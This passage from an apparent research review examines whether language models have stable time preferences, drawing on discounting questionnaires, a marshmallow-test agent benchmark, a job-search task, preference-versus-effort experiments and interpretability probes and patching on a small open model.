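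Findings about one company's models can become outdated within months, even when the question stays the same. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in this study dates from June 2025 and had a rate of 5.4%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released that November, had a rate twice as high. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 about a year later. None of these estimates covers a model released in 2026.

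### What a hyperbolic curve shows

Mazeika and colleagues consider the hyperbolic fit highly significant because, they argue, a hyperbolic function gives more weight to long-term outcomes. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

This follows only if the two functions are about equally steep at short delays. The weight an agent gives a distant outcome depends on k as well as on the shape of the function. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per year gives an outcome ten years away a weight of 0.09, while an exponential discounter with an annual factor of 0.95 gives it 0.60. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight than the exponential one only to outcomes more than about 87 years away. The longest delay in the experiment was five years, so any claim about weights beyond that is an extrapolation.

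The hyperbolic shape could also come from simple arithmetic. Under the formula 1/(1 + kt), the sum that matches $1,000 now is $1,000 × (1 + kt), which grows by the same amount every year ($500 in the invented example above). This is simple interest, whereas exponential discounting corresponds to compound interest. A model that reached its answers by adding a fixed amount for each month would therefore look like a hyperbolic discounter, whatever its preferences about the future.

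The later data on GPT-4o do not fit a hyperbola well either. In the study by Fish and colleagues, its rate was 12.7% for a delay of one month, about half that at six months, and then almost flat up to five years. The researchers suggest that a model may expect some fixed cost of waiting, such as the trouble of keeping track of a payment. The table tests this idea by comparing GPT-4o's rates with two hyperbolic functions and with a constant rate of 5.7% plus a one-off cost of 59 cents. (The calculation assumes continuous compounding.)

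| Delay | GPT-4o | Hyperbolic, k = 0.128 a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.07 a year | 5.7% a year plus 59 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.7% | 12.7% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| 6 months | 6.4% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 12.0% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 years | 6.0% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% |

A hyperbola can match either the first rate or the later ones, while a constant rate with a fixed cost comes close to all four. But the fixed-cost explanation has two adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only one, which makes it easier to fit, so four data points aren't enough to decide between them. They do show that a discount rate that falls with delay need not be hyperbolic.

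For several newer models, the discount rate doesn't fall as the delay grows. Nine of the 16 had their highest rate at one month, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Five had their highest rate at five years, which hyperbolic discounting can't produce, although two of those five gave rather inconsistent answers at that delay.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, looked for hyperbolic discounting more directly. They based a question on an example of hyperbolic discounting from Frederick and colleagues' review, asked each model 100 times, and classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither. GPT-4 gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the human-like answer, and Llama 3 70B gave it 93 times.

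These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the four companies' models did not all discount in the same way. The 100 repetitions also add less evidence than they seem to. Bini and colleagues treat each repetition as a separate participant, but 100 identical answers from one model show only that it answers that wording consistently. Different sums or delays could produce a different result.

Larger and more advanced models were less likely to give rational answers to their six questions about preferences, five of which concerned risk or uncertainty. The researchers suspect this is partly because companies train models on human feedback, which rewards answers people like. If so, a model would have picked up any hyperbolic pattern in its answers from people, and the pattern would be weak evidence of what the model would do to obtain a later reward.

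### How far a prompt moves the answer

If a model's discount rate is a stable preference, irrelevant details in the prompt should not affect it. Fish and colleagues tested this by varying the user's name across 36 options in prompts to six models. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect. So a model's discount rate is repeatable when the question stays the same.

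A relevant instruction, however, does change the rate. In the competence check, a single sentence made nearly every model apply whatever rate the user wanted. The rate of about 5% that a model applies without such a sentence is therefore a default that users can override.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models vaguer instructions and a list of eight questions. Each question offered a choice between money in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier amount fell from 20 cents to 13 cents over the list, one cent at a time. The model had to reply with the number of the first question at which it would wait, and the researchers converted this number into a discount factor.

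They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and measured how much the factor changed. The largest possible change was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

The results don't show that the other ten models had firm preferences. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial whatever the instructions, and GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied widely. Yet Fish and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-4o, released in November 2024, applied stated interest rates correctly 98% of the time. They let it explain its reasoning, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues asked for only a number summarizing eight comparisons. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini reason before they answer, so this format would have hindered them less.

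The list of choices is also too coarse to measure ordinary discount rates. A model that switches at the second question gives up 19 cents for 20 cents three weeks later, a return of about 5%, or 89% a year. A model with a yearly discount rate of 5% would switch at the same question as one with a rate of 80%.

DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also changed their answers with the role they were given. Both favoured later rewards when told to be a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling them they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made little difference. Both were also patient when told to act as an AI agent, which Mazyaki and colleagues take as a sign that the models see themselves as future-oriented. But this instruction has the same form as the one to be a finance minister, so the models may simply have answered as they thought an AI would.

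Role instructions had smaller effects in the older models that Bini and colleagues tested. Telling them to think as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by an average of 4.3 percentage points, while telling them to think as an ordinary retail investor lowered it by 3.9 points.

A language model that answers as an impatient character when prompted to may still have preferences of its own, just as a patient person can answer a questionnaire as an impatient character would and remain patient. An observer can learn what the person prefers by watching how they spend their own money. With a language model, the observer often has only its answers to other prompts, and separate evidence is needed to show whether those answers predict what the model does in a long task.

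### Whose preference the answer expresses

The studies ask for different people's choices, although all of them report the results as the model's discounting or time preference.

| Study | Whose choice the model has to give |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Its own |
| Goli and Singh | That of a survey participant paid in tokens |
| Fish and colleagues | One made on behalf of a user |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | Its own, or that of an AI, a man, a woman, a finance minister and so on |
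| Bini and colleagues | Its own, or that of a rational or retail investor |

The models Goli and Singh tested sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so the researchers edited the conversation to begin with the model agreeing to act as a survey participant. Their estimates therefore describe how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose after accepting that role.

A model may take on such a role without being told to. Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain their answers to the 20-cent questions. One DeepSeek model had switched at the seventh question, where the early payment was 14 cents. When they asked how it knew this was the right point, it replied that it had no use for money and had estimated how people usually choose in such experiments. It mentioned research on hyperbolic discounting and said it had aimed for an answer within the normal human range. On another run it had switched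 at the fifth question, and explained that both answers were plausible for a person. A Qwen3 model gave a similar account.

If these explanations are accurate, the answers are forecasts of human behaviour, and a hyperbolic curve drawn from them would show that the model knows how people discount. However, the models gave the explanations afterwards, when a question invited them to justify their answers, so the explanations may not describe how they arrived at the numbers. An arithmetic mistake in DeepSeek's explanation supports this doubt, since it describes the increase from 14 cents to 20 as about 30%, when it is 43%.

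In the test by Fish and colleagues, the model is supposed to consider someone else's interests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, turning down a return of almost 60% a year. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the money in an emergency, that the payment might never arrive, and that $5 was not worth a month of keeping track of it. It added that it didn't know how much the user had saved. The first two reasons are examples of changing needs and doubt, which were described earlier, and the third is a fixed burden of waiting. A cautious adviser could give all these reasons without having any time preference.

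Some evidence suggests that models choose differently for themselves and for others. Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen in a series of gambles, and then had it advise people of those ages. Role-playing and advising shifted its attitude to losses in different ways. For example, its advice to older people put less weight on losses than its advice to younger people. The experiment concerned risk and used only ten answers per question, so it doesn't show that the same is true of delay.

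A direct test would keep the sums and delays fixed and change only the question. The experimenter could ask what the model itself would choose, what it would choose for the user, what most people would choose, and which option is worth more at current interest rates. If the model's own choice always matched the one it attributed to most people, imitation would be the simplest explanation. If it matched the option worth more at current interest rates, the model would probably be calculating. A choice that consistently differed from the other three answers would be better evidence of a preference of the model's own.

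Even then, the model might look five years ahead only because the question asks it to, as it might when a prompt sets a deadline. A financial adviser can likewise take a client's retirement seriously without wanting to be involved in it.

### Small sums and large ones

People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Some psychologists attribute it to self-control, arguing that people try harder to resist an early reward when more is at stake. A model that shows the same effect does not necessarily exercise self-control.

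Models' answers point in this direction. A Gemini model in the study by Mazyaki and colleagues switched to the later payment only when the choice was between 15 cents and 20 cents three weeks later, which implies a rate of about 500% a year. Its explanation was that a gain of 4 cents was too small to justify the wait. When Fish and colleagues asked about $100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for one month was 6.8%. The studies also differ in wording and format, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would be to ask one model the same question about 20 cents, $100 and $1,000.

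A fixed cost of waiting would produce the effect even if self-control played no part. GPT-4o's answers about $100 were consistent with a rate of 5.7% a year plus a fixed cost of 59 cents. Over one month, that cost raises the apparent annual rate to 12.7%. If the cost stayed the same, the apparent rate for $1,000 would be only 6.4%, and waiting for 20 cents would be pointless. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's remark that the gain was only $5 suggests similar reasoning.

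A model could also have learned the effect from human answers, along with the rest of the human pattern. Both explanations are simpler than self-control, which requires a temptation to resist, and none of these questionnaires contains one.

### Time preference or the interest rate

A further problem, which also affects experiments on people, is that choices about money can reflect interest rates rather than how much someone cares about the future. Suppose a savings account pays 5% a year. Someone with no time preference should take $100 now over $104 in a year, because the $100 will grow to $105. If the later sum is $106, even a very impatient person should wait, provided they can borrow at 5%. They can borrow $100 today, repay $105 out of the $106, and keep the extra dollar. Anyone who can save and borrow freely at this rate should therefore switch at $105, however much they care about the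 future.

People rarely reason this way in experiments, and many can't borrow at such rates, so their answers may still reflect their patience. A language model trained on a great deal of text about finance is more likely to do the calculation. GPT-5's rates lie between 4.7% and 5.4% at all four delays, about what short-term US government debt paid for much of 2023 to 2025. A model that treated the question as a finance calculation would give very similar answers. Other models' higher rates may also reflect beliefs, for instance about the return on shares or the chance that a promised payment fails.

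The order of the results fits this account. The early models often failed basic checks and gave rates far above any market rate. As models became more competent, their answers became more consistent, and most of their rates settled near ordinary interest rates. On this account, the newer models are better at finance, but they may or may not be more patient. The change in the questions' wording could also explain some of this trend.

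Experimenters could separate beliefs from values by telling the model that savings accounts pay 1% in one version of the scenario and 12% in another, without saying what the user wants. If the switching point tracks the stated rate, the original answer probably reflected a belief about returns. The competence check doesn't separate the two, because it gives the model a rate to apply.

Experimenters could also ask about things that nobody can save, lend or borrow against, such as a day free of pain for a patient this year against two such days in five years. A model can't answer that question directly from the interest rate, so it has to weigh the two dates in some other way. It could still answer as it thinks a doctor or an average person would, so experimenters would have to vary the person concerned as well as the kind of reward.

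## Agents that must wait or plan over many steps

The questionnaires measure delay choice but not delay maintenance. Other researchers have given language models tasks that require a new choice at every step.

### A marshmallow test for language models

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child could have one treat at once or wait and get two. All its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each of 20 steps, a program gave the agent the number of minutes elapsed, and the agent replied that it would wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating at any step earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earned 2. Like the accumulation task for monkeys, this tests delay maintenance, although the minutes exist only in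 the text.

The researchers ran 19,200 agents, 300 in each of 64 conditions. The conditions combined four ages (child, adult, senior or none stated) with four attitudes to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none stated). Some agents worked alone, while others saw what the rest of their group of six had done. Some had to ask themselves questions before answering, while others could choose whether to.

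The survival curve, which shows the share of agents still waiting after each step, fell from 100% to 87.5% at the first decision, then declined slowly to 75.9% at the end. The hazard, which is the share of the remaining agents that eat at a given step, was 12.5% at the first decision and averaged less than 1% at the later ones. This drop could occur even if waiting never became easier for any agent. For example, if one agent in eight always ate at once and the others never ate, the hazard would fall from 12.5% to zero.

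Discounting can explain only the early burst of eating. At the first decision, an exponential discounter prefers 2 points after 20 steps to 1 point now if its discount factor is above about 0.966 per step. An agent that prefers to wait at that point has even more reason to wait later, because the delay before the 2 points gets shorter while eating still earns only 1. The same is true of a hyperbolic discounter. So an agent that knows when the larger reward will come, and cares only about the points and their delay, eats at the first decision or never. Nearly half of the agents that ate did so after the first decision, so something other than discounting must have led them to eat.

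To compare conditions, the researchers estimated how much each one changed the odds of eating at a given step. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. When the hazard is small, the odds ratio is close to the hazard ratio, which is one hazard divided by the other. Isolation had an odds ratio of 0.78, so an agent with a 1% chance of eating at some step in a group would have about a 0.78% chance alone. Forced self-questioning made eating more likely, with an odds ratio of 1.42. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may have focused attention on the temptation.

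The share of agents that lasted was similar whether they were isolated (76.3%) or in groups (75.4%), and whether questions were forced (74.1%) or optional (77.6%). The personas mattered far more. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating at a given step by 66, enough to raise a 0.5% chance to 25%. Being neutral about sweets instead of craving them multiplied the odds by 0.03.

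The 2025 workshop version of the paper gives the same figures, so it reports the same experiment rather than a replication. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a larger study by the same team, is a better check. It covers eight models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the original paper also tested. The larger study may include the original runs, since both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs.

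| | Original experiment | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 8 |
| Runs | 19,200 | 84,540 |
| Ate at the first decision | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Ate at any step | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Lasted to the end | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Effect of isolation | Odds ratio 0.78 | Close to none |

(Bogdanov and colleagues also report that 14,025 agents ate, which is 16.6% of all runs. The 17.6% may be an average across conditions.)

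The early burst was smaller across the eight models, and almost two-thirds of the agents that ate did so later. The effect of isolation nearly vanished, so it may have been specific to one model.

### Temptation or a familiar story

An agent that eats the marshmallow may be giving in to temptation or continuing a story it knows from its training text. The reasons agents wrote just before eating fit the second explanation better. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted these reasons into seven categories and found that 54% of the agents playing children mentioned an impulse or craving. Only 19% of those playing seniors did so, while 64% gave a cost-benefit argument.

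The timing of the reasons is also odd. Of the agents that ate in the last few steps, 42% cited costs and benefits and 20% cited fatigue or boredom. By then, the second point was only a few steps away, so an actual calculation of costs and benefits would have favoured waiting more strongly than ever. Written reasons may not reveal what caused a choice, and the researchers treat them only as text that accompanies it, but these resemble the reasons a restless or tired person would give.

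Stronger evidence comes from the original experiment, where almost every agent waited until the end when the prompt gave it neither an age nor an attitude to sweets. Most of the eating therefore depended on the role the prompt assigned. A model playing a child who craves sweets can produce the expected ending without wanting a marshmallow.

The agents without a role do not demonstrate self-control either. Waiting earned them two points instead of one and they lost nothing by it, so a model that simply picked the larger number would have waited just as long.

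A control for this would keep the rewards but remove the story. For example, an agent with no persona could close an account now for 1 credit or keep it open for 20 steps for 2 credits. Experimenters could lower the final reward to 0.9 credits. An agent that follows the rewards should then close the account at once, while one that has learned that waiting is rewarded in such tests would still wait.

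Researchers could also raise the early reward from 1 credit to 1.9. If agents then took it more often, even though waiting still earned more, the cause might be temptation, or it might be error, because agents make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Letting agents commit in advance to waiting, as in the commitment test at the gym, would help separate these explanations.

Experiments need a separate control for the effect of the agent's record of its own past choices. Experimenters could start two sets of copies of the agent at step 10, one with a record of ten waits and one without. If the copies without the record ate more often, the record was helping to keep the others waiting.

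### Searching for a job

The marshmallow test requires no planning, because the best policy is the same at every step. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), mostly economists in the US Federal Reserve System, used a harder problem in *What Do LLMs Want?* They gave eight open models a job-search task that the economist John McCall introduced in 1970. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

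In this task, an unemployed worker gets one job offer each day, at a daily wage w. A worker who accepts gets w every day from then on. One who refuses gets an income b for that day and sees a new offer the next day. The prompt states b, the average and spread of the offers, and the chance that the worker dies on any given day. The model must accept or refuse.

The answers reveal the lowest wage the model will accept, w*, which economists call the reservation wage. To see how it depends on the discount factor β, note that a job at wage w is worth w + βw + β²w + …, or w/(1 − β). At exactly w*, the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so refusing must also be worth w*/(1 − β). An agent that refuses gets b today, and tomorrow it can take the new offer or refuse again, whichever is better. This gives

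w*/(1 − β) = b + β·E[max(w, w*)]/(1 − β),

where E stands for the average over the offers that might come. The larger of w and w* equals w* plus any amount by which the new offer exceeds it, which is max(w − w*, 0). Substituting this and collecting the w* terms on the left gives

w* = b + [β/(1 − β)]·E[max(w − w*, 0)].

The lowest acceptable wage is the income while searching plus the value of the chance of a better offer. A higher β gives that chance more weight.

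Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200 a day. An impatient agent with β = 0.5 and b = $100 accepts anything above about $127. The other three agents in the table reject anything below $150, but only one of them is more patient than the first agent.

| Agent | β | b | Offers it expects | Average gain above w* | w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.5 | $100 | $100–$200 | $26.80 | $127 |
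| Patient | 0.8 | $100 | $100–$200 | $12.50 | $150 |
| Optimistic | 0.5 | $100 | $150–$250 | $50 | $150 |
| Higher income while searching | 0.5 | $137.50 | $100–$200 | $12.50 | $150 |

An observer who sees only that an agent refuses $140 can't tell which of these three it is. Cook and colleagues limit the problem by stating b and the distribution of offers in the prompt. They still have to assume that the model treats these figures as true and uses them correctly.

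The prompt for the job search also tells the model to maximise its lifetime income. Under that instruction, a dollar should count equally on every day the worker is alive, and the only reason to discount is the chance of dying. With a 5% chance of death each day, β should be 0.95, and the worker in the example should hold out for about $172. A much lower estimate of β would mean that the model was failing to follow the instruction, rather than showing a time preference it was free to express.

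### What the models accepted

For each set of conditions, the researchers presented a range of wages and looked for a cutoff below which the model refused and above which it accepted, allowing for some mistakes on both sides. They then looked for a discount factor that would make that cutoff optimal. Often no such discount factor existed, in many cases because the model's cutoff was below b. The formula never gives a w* below b, because no degree of impatience makes it sensible to take a job that pays less than searching does.

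Many models recognised McCall's problem in early tests, so the researchers also disguised it. In one mathematically equivalent version, the model owns an asset that pays a dividend of b and receives offers to buy it in exchange for a regular payment. The table gives the discount factors that their regressions imply for each version under average conditions. The first two columns of figures cover all the versions together.

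| Model | Cutoffs found | Share that some β explains | Implied β, job version | Implied β, asset version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 71% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 60% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 68% | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 43% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 44% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
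| OLMo 2 | 226 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.96 |

The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer and rarely had a cutoff. The larger models were generally more consistent, but the two Phi 4 models trained for reasoning did worse than the ordinary Phi 4.

Most of these estimates changed a lot when the story changed, and not always in the same direction. Mistral Small 3.1 looked much more patient as a job seeker than as an asset owner, while Phi 4 looked much less patient as a job seeker. Cook and colleagues suggest that the job version may lead a model to draw on what it has read about McCall's problem. Whether or not that is the cause, neither estimate can be the model's general discount factor.

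The estimates are also very low. A factor of 0.8 a day leaves a payment 30 days away with about 0.1% of its value, whereas the questionnaire rate common among newer models, about 5% a year, leaves it with 99.6%. The studies used different models, so this isn't a direct comparison. But a gap this large makes it more likely that the job-search figures reflect how models handle a difficult calculation rather than how much they value later payments.

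A simple rule of thumb could produce such figures. Suppose a model accepts any offer above the average without taking time into account. In the example, its cutoff would always be $150. An observer would infer a discount factor of 0.8 if b were $100, 0.71 if b were $120 and 0.44 if b were $140. A real time preference would not change with b. For Mistral Small 3.2 and all three Phi 4 models, the implied factor in the Fed data fell as b rose, and rose with the average offer. This rule would create that pattern, though other shortcuts might too. Gemma 3's estimates were steadier, except when b was higher than the average wage.

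The models' response to the risk of death supports the same conclusion. A higher risk should lower the reservation wage, because it leaves less time to benefit from a better job. But it had no clear effect in seven of the eight models, and in OLMo 2 the reservation wage went up. The researchers may have varied the risk too little to produce a clear effect, but the results give no sign that the models took it into account.

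Cook and colleagues then tried to change the models' patience. They described the model as a particular person, with details such as age and education, but these descriptions explained at most about 6% of the variation in its answers. They also used control vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept. To find one, researchers compare the model's activity on two prompts that differ in the concept. They then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it runs. A vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's implied discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. A vector for patience was similarly unreliable.

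The vector may have missed whatever drives Gemma 3's choices, so the model's resistance to it doesn't prove that Gemma 3 has a firm time preference. Phi 4's response shows that something other than patience can shift the estimate. Refusing an offer means taking a risk as well as waiting, so a model that became more willing to take risks would refuse offers for longer and look more patient.

### From preferences to advice and work

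A model's discount rate would matter more for safety if it affected what the model does when nobody asks about its preferences. Several experiments from 2026 test whether other kinds of preference have this effect, but none involves delay.

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models from two unnamed companies in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked each model to choose between two possible donation recipients at a time, drawn from a set of 72. The rankings derived from these choices closely matched those the models gave when asked to rank the recipients directly.

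The preferences also predicted the models' advice. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, all five models tended to recommend the one they had ranked higher, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models were more likely to refuse to advise when the entities ranked low. These effects are large, but the request for advice is much like the original question. A model could answer both from the same general impression of an entity, without preferring that it receive money.

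Testing whether preferences affect performance is more demanding. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

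The same team then gave the models longer tasks, using tools to answer research questions or solve hacking challenges. Success rates did not differ significantly between each model's five favourite entities and its five least favourite. This result can't rule out an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the research questions for each group of five, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points.

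By analogy, a model's discount rate may predict how it advises a user choosing between a payment now and a larger one later. The results give much less reason to expect the model to do worse work on a project because the benefits are ten years away.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect in work whose quality can vary. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. The researchers had already measured how each model ranked these outcomes. They paired entries so that one was written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the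 bottom third. A panel of three language models then picked the better entry without seeing the promise.

The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The method could detect better work, since adding an instruction to make the greatest possible effort produced the better entry 77% of the time, with a clear gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better entry 61% of the time.

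Weak preferences probably don't explain this result, since larger gaps in preference did not lead to larger gaps in quality, and a promise to save 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no promise. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an account of the experiment, objected that the models could probably tell the sponsor was fictional. The reply was that the models' reasoning rarely expressed such doubts, and that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the work. When winning would fund something like a bioweapon, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written when nothing was promised, even after the researchers removed refusals. This is good evidence that the models took in what the prompt said, but weaker evidence that they believed it, because a model trained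 to avoid helping with weapons may hold back even when it thinks the case is fictional.

Training may also explain why preferred outcomes had no effect. Slama and colleagues point out that companies train models strongly to be helpful, which could hide the influence of other preferences. The models were clearly not doing their best in the writing tasks, since a simple exhortation improved their work. They may have been aiming for the standard they thought the user wanted, and a promise about pandas gave them no information about that standard. If so, the preferences might still matter where the user's wishes are less clear.

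The experiment also shows that a similar test of time preference would first need an outcome that the model works harder to get when there is no delay. Otherwise, a model could write equally good essays for a reward that arrives today and one that arrives in ten years simply because the reward has no effect on its work at either date, and this would not show that it is patient. Animal researchers do a similar check when they confirm that a monkey wants the larger amount when neither amount is delayed.

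Harmful outcomes are a possible starting point because they did affect the quality of the model's work. Experimenters could vary only the date of the harm and see whether quality recovers as the date gets later. A recovery would look like discounting, but it could also mean the model considers distant harms less likely. If quality stayed low at every date, the model might be giving distant harms full weight, or it might be reacting to the mention of a weapon without considering when anyone would use it.

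### Checking whether choices fit one goal

A single discount rate is a useful summary only if the same goal explains most of a model's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check this for medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

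They then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. If the model puts the chance of illness at 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalties are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the illness. If no set of penalties predicts most of the decisions, the model is not consistently pursuing a goal of this kind.

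The best-fitting costs predicted 61% of Llama 4 Scout's decisions, 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, 75% of GPT-5's with high reasoning and 82% of GPT-5's with minimal reasoning. These figures call for some caution because the models almost always deferred in some settings. A cost function that assigns deferral a very low cost would predict nearly every decision there, even if the model deferred without comparing costs.

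The models described their own goals poorly. The costs they reported predicted only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Telling them which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes the wrong way. Experimenters should therefore infer a model's discount rate from its choices instead of asking the model for it.

The same method would work for delays. Suppose a model is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year, and in a separate conversation gives the later payment a 90% chance of arriving. The expected later payment is $108, so the discount factor is about 0.93, rather than the 0.83 calculated from the choice alone. Experimenters would then check whether that factor predicts the model's choices about other sums and delays, and does so better than a simple rule such as always waiting.

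Yamin and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of removing doubt. When they put the correct probability of illness in the prompt, the models' decisions changed by more than the new information could explain. The models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen relative to the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. Guaranteeing both payments in a test of patience could similarly change how a model weighs the two dates, as well as what it believes. Asking about beliefs in a separate conversation avoids this, provided the model relies on the same beliefs when it chooses.

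## Evidence from inside language models

Two models can make the same choices for different reasons, and the identification theorems show that observing more choices of the same kind may not reveal the difference. If a language model is open, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, alter some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

### Three tools

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in it. Within a layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a component called an MLP processes each token separately.

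A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers, such as whether a text concerns the near or the distant future. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, then copy one component's activity from the first run into the second. If y is the model's log-odds of giving one of the two answers, the effect is

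recovery = (y with the copy − y in the second run) / (y in the first run − y in the second run).

A recovery of 0 means that the copied activity made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the first answer.

The third tool is the steering vector, another name for the control vectors that Cook and colleagues used in the job-search task. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the vector for short-sightedness comes from comparing the model's activity at two answers, such as $10 now and $100 after a week, over 250 questions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) had already included a preference for short-term rewards among the behaviours it steered.

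### Where a small model handles time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied all three tools to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. The model answers without reasoning first, which makes it easier to line up the tokens of two prompts for patching.

The probe was trained on pairs of answers to the same question that differed in outlook but contained no time words. For example, one answer might have an organisation focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting" and the other on "culture-building and capability development". The probe worked best at layer 26, where it classified 119 of the 120 held-out answers correctly (99.2%). It also scored above 95% on a separate set of answers that mentioned dates. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

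This result is little evidence of what the model prefers. The probe classified answers that the researchers had written into the prompt, so it could score just as well on a model that always chose the first option. It was already about 80% accurate at the first layer, which suggests that much of the distinction can be made from wording alone.

Patching gives more direct evidence about the choice. In one case, the model could choose $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years. It chose the $500,000, but switched to the $20,000 when the researchers added a sentence setting a deadline of 8 months. They then copied the activity at the last token before the choice from the run with the deadline into the run without it. Copying at layer 20 restored about 10% of the difference between the runs, and copying at layer 24 restored nearly all of it, so the deadline began to determine the answer between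 those layers.

Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention component of layer 24 mattered most. Corrupting it removed about 56% of the difference between the two answers, but restoring it alone recovered much less. Attention in layer 21 and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35 came next.

Much of this machinery may process the deadline stated in the prompt rather than a preference of the model's own. In 57 of the 71 pairs both prompts set a deadline, and in 10 neither did. In those 10, patching the MLPs had little effect, and patching attention had an effect mainly in layers 21 and 22. Ten pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they provide the most direct evidence about the model's default preference.

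These layers process more than preferences. Attention in layer 24 was also the most important component when the model only had to classify a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. Another probe, in roughly the same layers, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error.

### From a range of dates to a two-way choice

A chat prompt ends with a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded activity at these markers for 4,588 investment prompts. Some prompts had no deadline, and the others had deadlines ranging from one second to five centuries. They plotted the directions in which the activity varied most.

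At the first marker, the model's representations of the prompts were ordered by deadline, from seconds to centuries, but prompts that would lead it to choose the early payment overlapped with those that would lead it to choose the later one. Three markers later, the two groups were clearly separate. The output of the attention components changed shape over the same tokens, mainly in layers 18 to 24. The researchers conclude that attention turns a graded representation of time into a two-way choice just before the model starts its answer.

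The plots fit this account but don't prove it, because there was no formal test of how well the groups separate. At the last marker, the groups were apart in the early layers, well before the layers where patching affected the answer. That early separation may come from differences in the prompts, since the deadline influences which payment the model chooses. Patching the activity at each marker in turn would show where the model makes the choice.

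The graded quantity is also the deadline in the question. A calculator with no preference about time would also need to represent it to check whether a payment arrives in time.

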